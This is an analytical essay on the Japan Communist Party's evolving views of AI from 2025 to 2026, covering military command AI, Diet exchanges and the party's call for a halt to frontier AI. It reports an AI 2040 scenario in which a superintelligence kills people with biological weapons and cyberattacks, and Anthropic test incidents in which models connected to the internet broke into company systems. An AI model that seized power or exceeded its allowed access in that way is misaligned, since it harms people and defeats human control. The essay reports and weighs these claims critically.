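During 2026 the party's attention moved from drones to command systems. The United States began attacking Iran in February, and the Defence Ministry studied how American forces had used AI. Akahata reported in August that the ministry had noted an American official's testimony that the Maven system had cut the time from detecting a target to attacking it from hours to minutes. According to the ministry, Maven had also proposed which units, munitions and routes to use. Palantir Technologies, an American company, supplies Maven.

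In an upper-house committee on 8 July, Daimon Mikishi of the JCP raised reports that the Self-Defense Forces were considering Palantir's software. He argued that the software would draw Japan into the American chain of command and away from its "exclusively defence-oriented" policy, under which Japan uses force only after an attack. He also said that Britain, Germany and France had signed contracts with Palantir and then ended them, partly over worries about control of their own forces; Akahata gives no details of the contracts. Yoshino Koji, a Defence Ministry official responsible for cyber security, replied that the ministry had not decided to adopt the system. He added that promoting AI was important so that Japan and the United States could respond together.

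Jiji's informed sources said the government planned to put Japanese AI at the heart of the command system for the sake of "AI sovereignty", while Akahata, the party's newspaper, described an American system as the likely choice. Akahata linked the plan to strikes on enemy bases, which it calls pre-emptive attacks; the government says Japan may strike such bases only in response to an attack. To support the link, Akahata cited a 9 June post in which the ministry called stronger command and communications, using AI, a precondition for long-range missiles and unmanned equipment. It also reported that Mitsubishi Heavy had been designing command software for those missiles since fiscal 2024.

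By September the Defense Ministry was saying publicly that Japan's forces must keep up with the speed of American decision-making, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026). It planned to reflect this conclusion in the year-end revision of Japan's three main security documents. Those documents, rather than anything under the AI Promotion Act, were to decide how the military would use AI.

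The Defense AI Vision followed on 27 November. Kyodo, in The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026), saw stronger language on human oversight: the old policy required human involvement, while under the new one "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility". The journalist Kojima Hiroaki (2026), in *防衛省はなぜAI活用を急ぐのか*, instead emphasised the ministry's plans to go much further in using AI. The document supports both readings. The ministry repeated that it did not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, and wrote that it did not want command and control in which AI decides. But it also planned to move beyond having people merely check AI's output. In future, people would set a system's purpose and authority, supervise it according to the risk, and intervene when necessary. This is sensible for office work, but applied to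 weapons it could describe the drone in the valley quite well. The ministry has left the details of where humans will supervise AI, and in which missions, for the implementation plan.

Yamazoe Taku of the JCP questioned officials about the Vision in the upper house's foreign affairs and defence committee on 1 December, Akahata reported. He asked who would take responsibility if forces acting under AI issued a wrong command or took a wrong action. Nakano Shigeaki, a Defence Ministry official, said the ministry would continue to study this. The ministry had made human responsibility its first principle four days earlier, but it could not say whether responsibility would fall on the commander who accepted the AI's proposal, the staff who set the system's limits or the officials who approved it.

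The ministry had credited the American system with making rapid attacks in Iran possible, but Yamazoe then cited press reports that overreliance on it had caused the mistaken bombing of a school. Akahata records no reply on the school. He also noted that the ministry had credited AI with helping to locate senior Iranian officials to be killed, and asked whether it approved of pre-emptive attacks. Mannami Manabu, head of the ministry's defence policy bureau, replied that the ministry's assessment was not a judgement under international law.

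That distinction is fair in a study of military technique, but it is a poor basis for buying the technique. A system that finds targets in minutes is worth little if some of them are schools, and the ministry's guideline makes legality a condition of developing such systems. However, the guideline covers research and development, so finished software from abroad may not go through the same review.

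Yamazoe demanded that the ministry drop AI for command and that Japan lead efforts toward binding international rules on autonomous weapons. The government has preferred to continue talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members have failed to agree to open negotiations on binding rules and will keep drafting a text until 2028, according to 日本時事新聞. Yamazoe also warned that the foreign command AI in next year's budget request might lead Japan to strike other countries under the direction of American AI. Shared software does not by itself transfer command, and the ministry says it will keep the ability to update, stop or replace any supplier's system. Kojima doubts that this will be easy while American companies dominate the market. But giving up command AI would not make Japan independent either, because its forces would have to rely on American analysis they could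 neither match nor check for as long as the alliance lasted. The party's remedy therefore works only together with its older aim of ending the alliance.

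## The dangers of AI as the party and its newspaper describe them

Most of what the public can learn about the JCP's view of AI comes from the party's own press. Akahata ("Red Flag") is a daily newspaper with a separate Sunday edition, and it is also part of the party's organisation. A section of the draft resolution for the next party congress, which Akahata printed in October 2026, covers party activity centred on the paper, including winning readers, delivering copies and collecting subscriptions.

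Akahata is a good source for what the party said, because its editors want JCP members' questions on the record and its editorials state the party's line. It also breaks news. In 2022 its Sunday edition reported that Liberal Democratic factions had failed to declare fundraising income, which later became a national scandal. But it has a stake in how readers see a bill's effects or a minister's answers, and it often cuts an official's reply to half a sentence. Some details also need checking. An editorial of 1 October 2026 described a UN Security Council meeting in September as the first on AI and security, although the council had debated AI and international peace in July 2023.

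### The 2025 votes in the party press and elsewhere

This comparison takes the party's account of the AI bill votes from Japan Press Weekly's English reports, not Akahata's Japanese ones. Japan Press Weekly's April 2025 report covered the bill's purpose in one clause and was almost entirely about drones. Apart from predicting highly lethal weapons, its May report did not describe what the new law would do. Neither report mentions that the law has no penalties or that the government meant it to deal with misuse.

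The prediction is not false, but the possible effect it describes is far from anything in the Act, which mentions security only as a reason for research capacity and competitiveness.

The general press left out different things. Kyodo named misinformation, disinformation and misuse as the risks, noted that the law has no penalties and compared it with the European Union's. It mentioned neither military use nor the JCP. The Yomiuri's English paper, The Japan News, named misinformation, discrimination and violations of citizens' rights. It quoted without comment the phrase that Shiokawa had attacked, about AI being important "from a security perspective". It listed the five parties in favour but not those against. Jiji also named the main supporters.

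Someone who read only these reports from Kyodo or The Japan News would not have known that a party had opposed the bill over weapons. The reports were short and written for foreign readers, and the agencies' Japanese coverage may have been fuller. Editors also had a fair reason to leave out such a small party when the bill was passing comfortably.

### From military use to loss of control

In the summer of 2026, the party quickly broadened its view of the dangers of AI. On 27 July, Akahata ran an editorial whose headline called military use of AI impermissible. The editorial cited drones and target-selection systems in the wars in Ukraine and Iran, and the Self-Defense Forces' plans for AI. It also discussed office workers losing their jobs, profits gathering in a few giant companies, and fake news, fraud and manipulation of opinion on social media.

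The editorial opened with a warning from Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs a UN expert panel on AI. He said the results could be catastrophic if risk management failed to keep up. Akahata did not elaborate on the warning. It called for international cooperation and democratic oversight but did not mention halting AI development.

Shii Kazuo, now the party's chair, went much further four weeks later. At a lecture he gave on Marx's *Capital* in Kyoto on 23 August, someone who designed machinery for a private company asked him how to make sense of AI. According to Akahata, Shii said Marx would have studied it thoroughly, as he had studied the factory machinery of his own day, and would have looked for both harm and promise. He said AI differed from earlier machines because it could replace the human intellect.

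Shii described two kinds of harm, one of which came from using AI for profit. He cited an International Labour Organization estimate that generative AI would affect about a quarter of the world's jobs, and noted that this did not mean those jobs would disappear. He also described workplaces where AI monitors employees and they lose pay for small movements. Data centres consume power and water, and training data may reveal people's political beliefs. Shii considered war the worst use of AI, and its connection to nuclear weapons the most dangerous case. He said a person deciding whether to launch them might remember Hiroshima and Nagasaki and hesitate, but AI would not.

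Shii considered the other category of danger, loss of human control, more serious. He said that companies and states were racing each other, AI was beginning to improve itself, and people might soon be unable to keep up. He wanted the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human intelligence, to stop at the present stage. He compared the problem to monkeys being unable to control humans because humans are more intelligent. He also described a scenario from *AI 2040*, a July report by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others. In it, an unchecked race produces superintelligence by early 2031, and the AI decides that people are in its way and kills them with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

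The monkey comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people design AI, choose what it learns and test it before release, and monkeys did none of this with humans. Greater intelligence therefore does not by itself determine who will be in control. But the comparison sensibly puts the burden of proof on the developer. A company that means to build something cleverer than its staff ought to be able to explain how the staff will control it.

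Shii blamed capitalism for both kinds of danger. According to Akahata's summary, he called for an urgent international agreement under the present system and said a fundamental solution would be possible if the world moved to socialism and planned its economies. Profit explains much of the rush to develop AI, but less of the rivalry between states. The Soviet Union had a planned economy and still raced the United States to build nuclear weapons. Shii's remedy allows for this only because he imagines worldwide socialism, which would have to end the rivalry as well as the profit motive.

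By 1 October, loss of control had become the main AI danger in Akahata's editorials too. Akahata cited an Anthropic researcher who had resigned with a warning that AI might wipe out humanity, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for slower development. It also wrote that AI had run out of control and broken into companies' systems dozens of times that year. The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed between July and September happened while its models were taking cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the models reckless. The four cases are good evidence of poor control, but they fall well short of showing that AI has turned against its developers.

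### The demand of 1 October 2026

On the same day, JCP Diet members sent a written demand to Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae and the digital minister, Furukawa Toshiharu. In it, they granted that AI could improve people's lives in many fields, but described two dangers: frontier AI, the most advanced kind, escaping human control, and big companies using AI in ways that damage jobs, rights and the environment.

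The party wanted Japan to ask the United States, China and other leading developers to "pause or ban" frontier AI and regulate it at once. It also wanted Japan to press the UN and other governments to start talks on an agreement to stop development, verify safety and keep humans in control.

At home, it asked the government to:

- investigate, supervise and guide companies that develop AI or use it on a large scale, and those that invest heavily in it;
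- protect workers, privacy, copyright and the people who live near data centres;
- end military use of AI, including the plan for AI in the Self-Defense Forces' command system;
- create a supervisor with its own powers and expertise, independent of both the government and AI businesses.

The independent supervisor would fill a gap in the AI Promotion Act, which leaves supervision to the cabinet. The demand for investigation and guidance adds less, because the Act already provides for both. The party does not ask for fines. It does not name the Act either, but it attacks the thinking behind the law, telling the government to stop putting development, use and competitiveness first.

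The demand to halt frontier AI is also vague. A pause and a ban are different policies, and the party does not say when a pause would end or how powerful a system must be to count as frontier AI. In August, Shii wanted to stop superintelligence, which does not yet exist, but five weeks later his party wanted to stop the most advanced AI in general, which would affect systems that companies are training now. Negotiators would need to draw a line somewhere between the two, perhaps based on computing power or on what a model can do in tests.

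### AI in the party programme

The party now proposes to write the danger of AI into its programme. The central committee met from 12 to 14 October to prepare for the congress, which will run from 18 to 22 January 2027, according to Akahata. The text remains a draft until the congress.

Shii's report to the committee lists AI under international solidarity, beside the climate crisis and the fight against xenophobia. The draft resolution treats AI and climate together as threats to human survival, and separately includes fair regulation of AI among its proposals for Japan. In an online talk that Akahata published on 21 November, Shii said AI belonged in the programme because it might drive humanity to extinction. In his closing speech to the committee, reported by Akahata, he said members had welcomed the passages on AI and climate as fresh and pioneering.

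The revision's main purpose is to put human freedom at the centre of the party's picture of a communist society, with "free time" as the condition for it. AI could serve that aim, since Shii names shorter working hours first among AI's benefits, ahead of advances in medicine and science. He said in Kyoto that he used AI every day to look things up and make calculations. The party objects to who controls AI and what they use it for, but does not reject the technology itself.

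Akahata covered the smaller dangers on 15 November, in its fullest account of the concerns raised in the drafts. It reported that Japan's data centres may need ten times as much electricity in fiscal 2035 as in 2026, and that one centre can use 700 to 1,500 tonnes of cooling water a day. It also listed AI-made sexual images, the copying of actors' voices and racial discrimination. It mentioned stronger government surveillance only in passing, although the party had fought the cyber defence bill over surveillance in 2025. The October demand does not mention government surveillance.

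### What changed after 2025

The table compares the party's case against the bill, as Japan Press Weekly reported it, with its position in late 2026.

| | Spring 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Military use | A ban, argued from armed drones, lethality and Article 9 | An end to it, argued from errors, command by AI and nuclear escalation |
| Loss of human control | Weapons that choose their own targets | Frontier AI of any kind |
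| Jobs and environment | Not reported | Laws to protect workers and residents |
| Privacy, copyright, deepfakes | Not reported in the AI bill debate | Protection against all three |
| Supervision | Not reported | An independent body |
| Action abroad | Not reported | An international halt to frontier AI |

The party's demand to end military use of AI barely changed, but its reasons improved. In the October demand's passage on military AI, the party argues that AI may misidentify a target, malfunction or act on false information, and that commanders may have too little time to understand what is happening before a conflict escalates. The passage does not mention Article 9, and someone who thinks the Self-Defense Forces are lawful can share these concerns, but they are still no reason to forbid logistics software.

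Loss of control also replaced military use in first place, and the party has not quite settled whether war belongs under loss of control or capitalist use. The October demand lists the spread of military AI among the ways control might fail, but in November Akahata put it back under capitalist use.

The party attributes the change to events. Akahata reported that Yamazoe Taku, the party's policy chief, told reporters on 1 October that within a few months experts had come to describe frontier AI as a threat to human survival, and that Japan should act before matters got worse. The dates partly support him, since the resignation at Anthropic and Amodei's appeal both came in September. But Shii also cited a 2023 statement in which hundreds of researchers ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The party could have used that warning against the bill in 2025, before the events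 of 2026 made it urgent and gave it a wide audience.

The October demand relies heavily on warnings from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, and treats them as proof that the danger is close. This is odd, because the party blames the danger on their pursuit of profit. Their warnings deserve some weight because a slowdown would cost them money, but strict rules could also protect large companies from smaller rivals. The break-ins are better evidence because they do not require trusting anyone's motives.

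### The government's reply and the race between the United States and China

Yamazoe, Shiokawa and Kira Yoshiko, an upper-house member, handed the demand to Fukunaga Tetsuro, a senior official in the Cabinet Office's AI policy office. Shiokawa asked whether the government recognised that the risk from high-performance AI was now greater than the AI Basic Plan of 14 July 2026 had indicated. Fukunaga said it did, and that a review of the AI Promotion Act was "in view".

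This was a notable admission because the cabinet had adopted the plan less than three months earlier. But it comes from Akahata's account of a meeting outside the Diet, and the phrase "in view" doesn't commit the government to anything. A review might also lead to changes that have little to do with the party's demands. Akahata reports no reply on an international halt or on military use.

One objection to the halt is that Japan cannot stop a race between the United States and China. President Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy humanity a hoax, as Akahata reported, so the United States is unlikely to stop at Japan's request.

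The party concedes that Japan cannot avert the danger alone, but argues that Japan cannot treat the matter as other countries' business because the danger would reach Japanese people whoever built the AI. Akahata added that more than twenty leaders had signed a statement, proposed by Finland and Norway, calling for international safety management of AI. It also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling the Security Council that unfriendly rivals had cooperated before in their common interest.

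That is a good reason to try, but it does not explain how Japan would succeed. Japan has some leverage because chipmakers around the world depend on Japanese materials and equipment, yet the party proposes only diplomacy. The party also does not say how inspectors would tell whether a country had stopped. Data centres are large and hard to hide, but an inspector outside one cannot easily tell whether its computers are training a new model or running an old one.

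Even so, Japan would risk little by asking, since the party does not tie the request to a halt in Japan's own AI development. The objection is stronger against the demand on military AI. The party wants Japanese diplomats to ask other countries to give up dangerous military uses, but it wants Japan to stop its own command project at once, whatever those countries answer.
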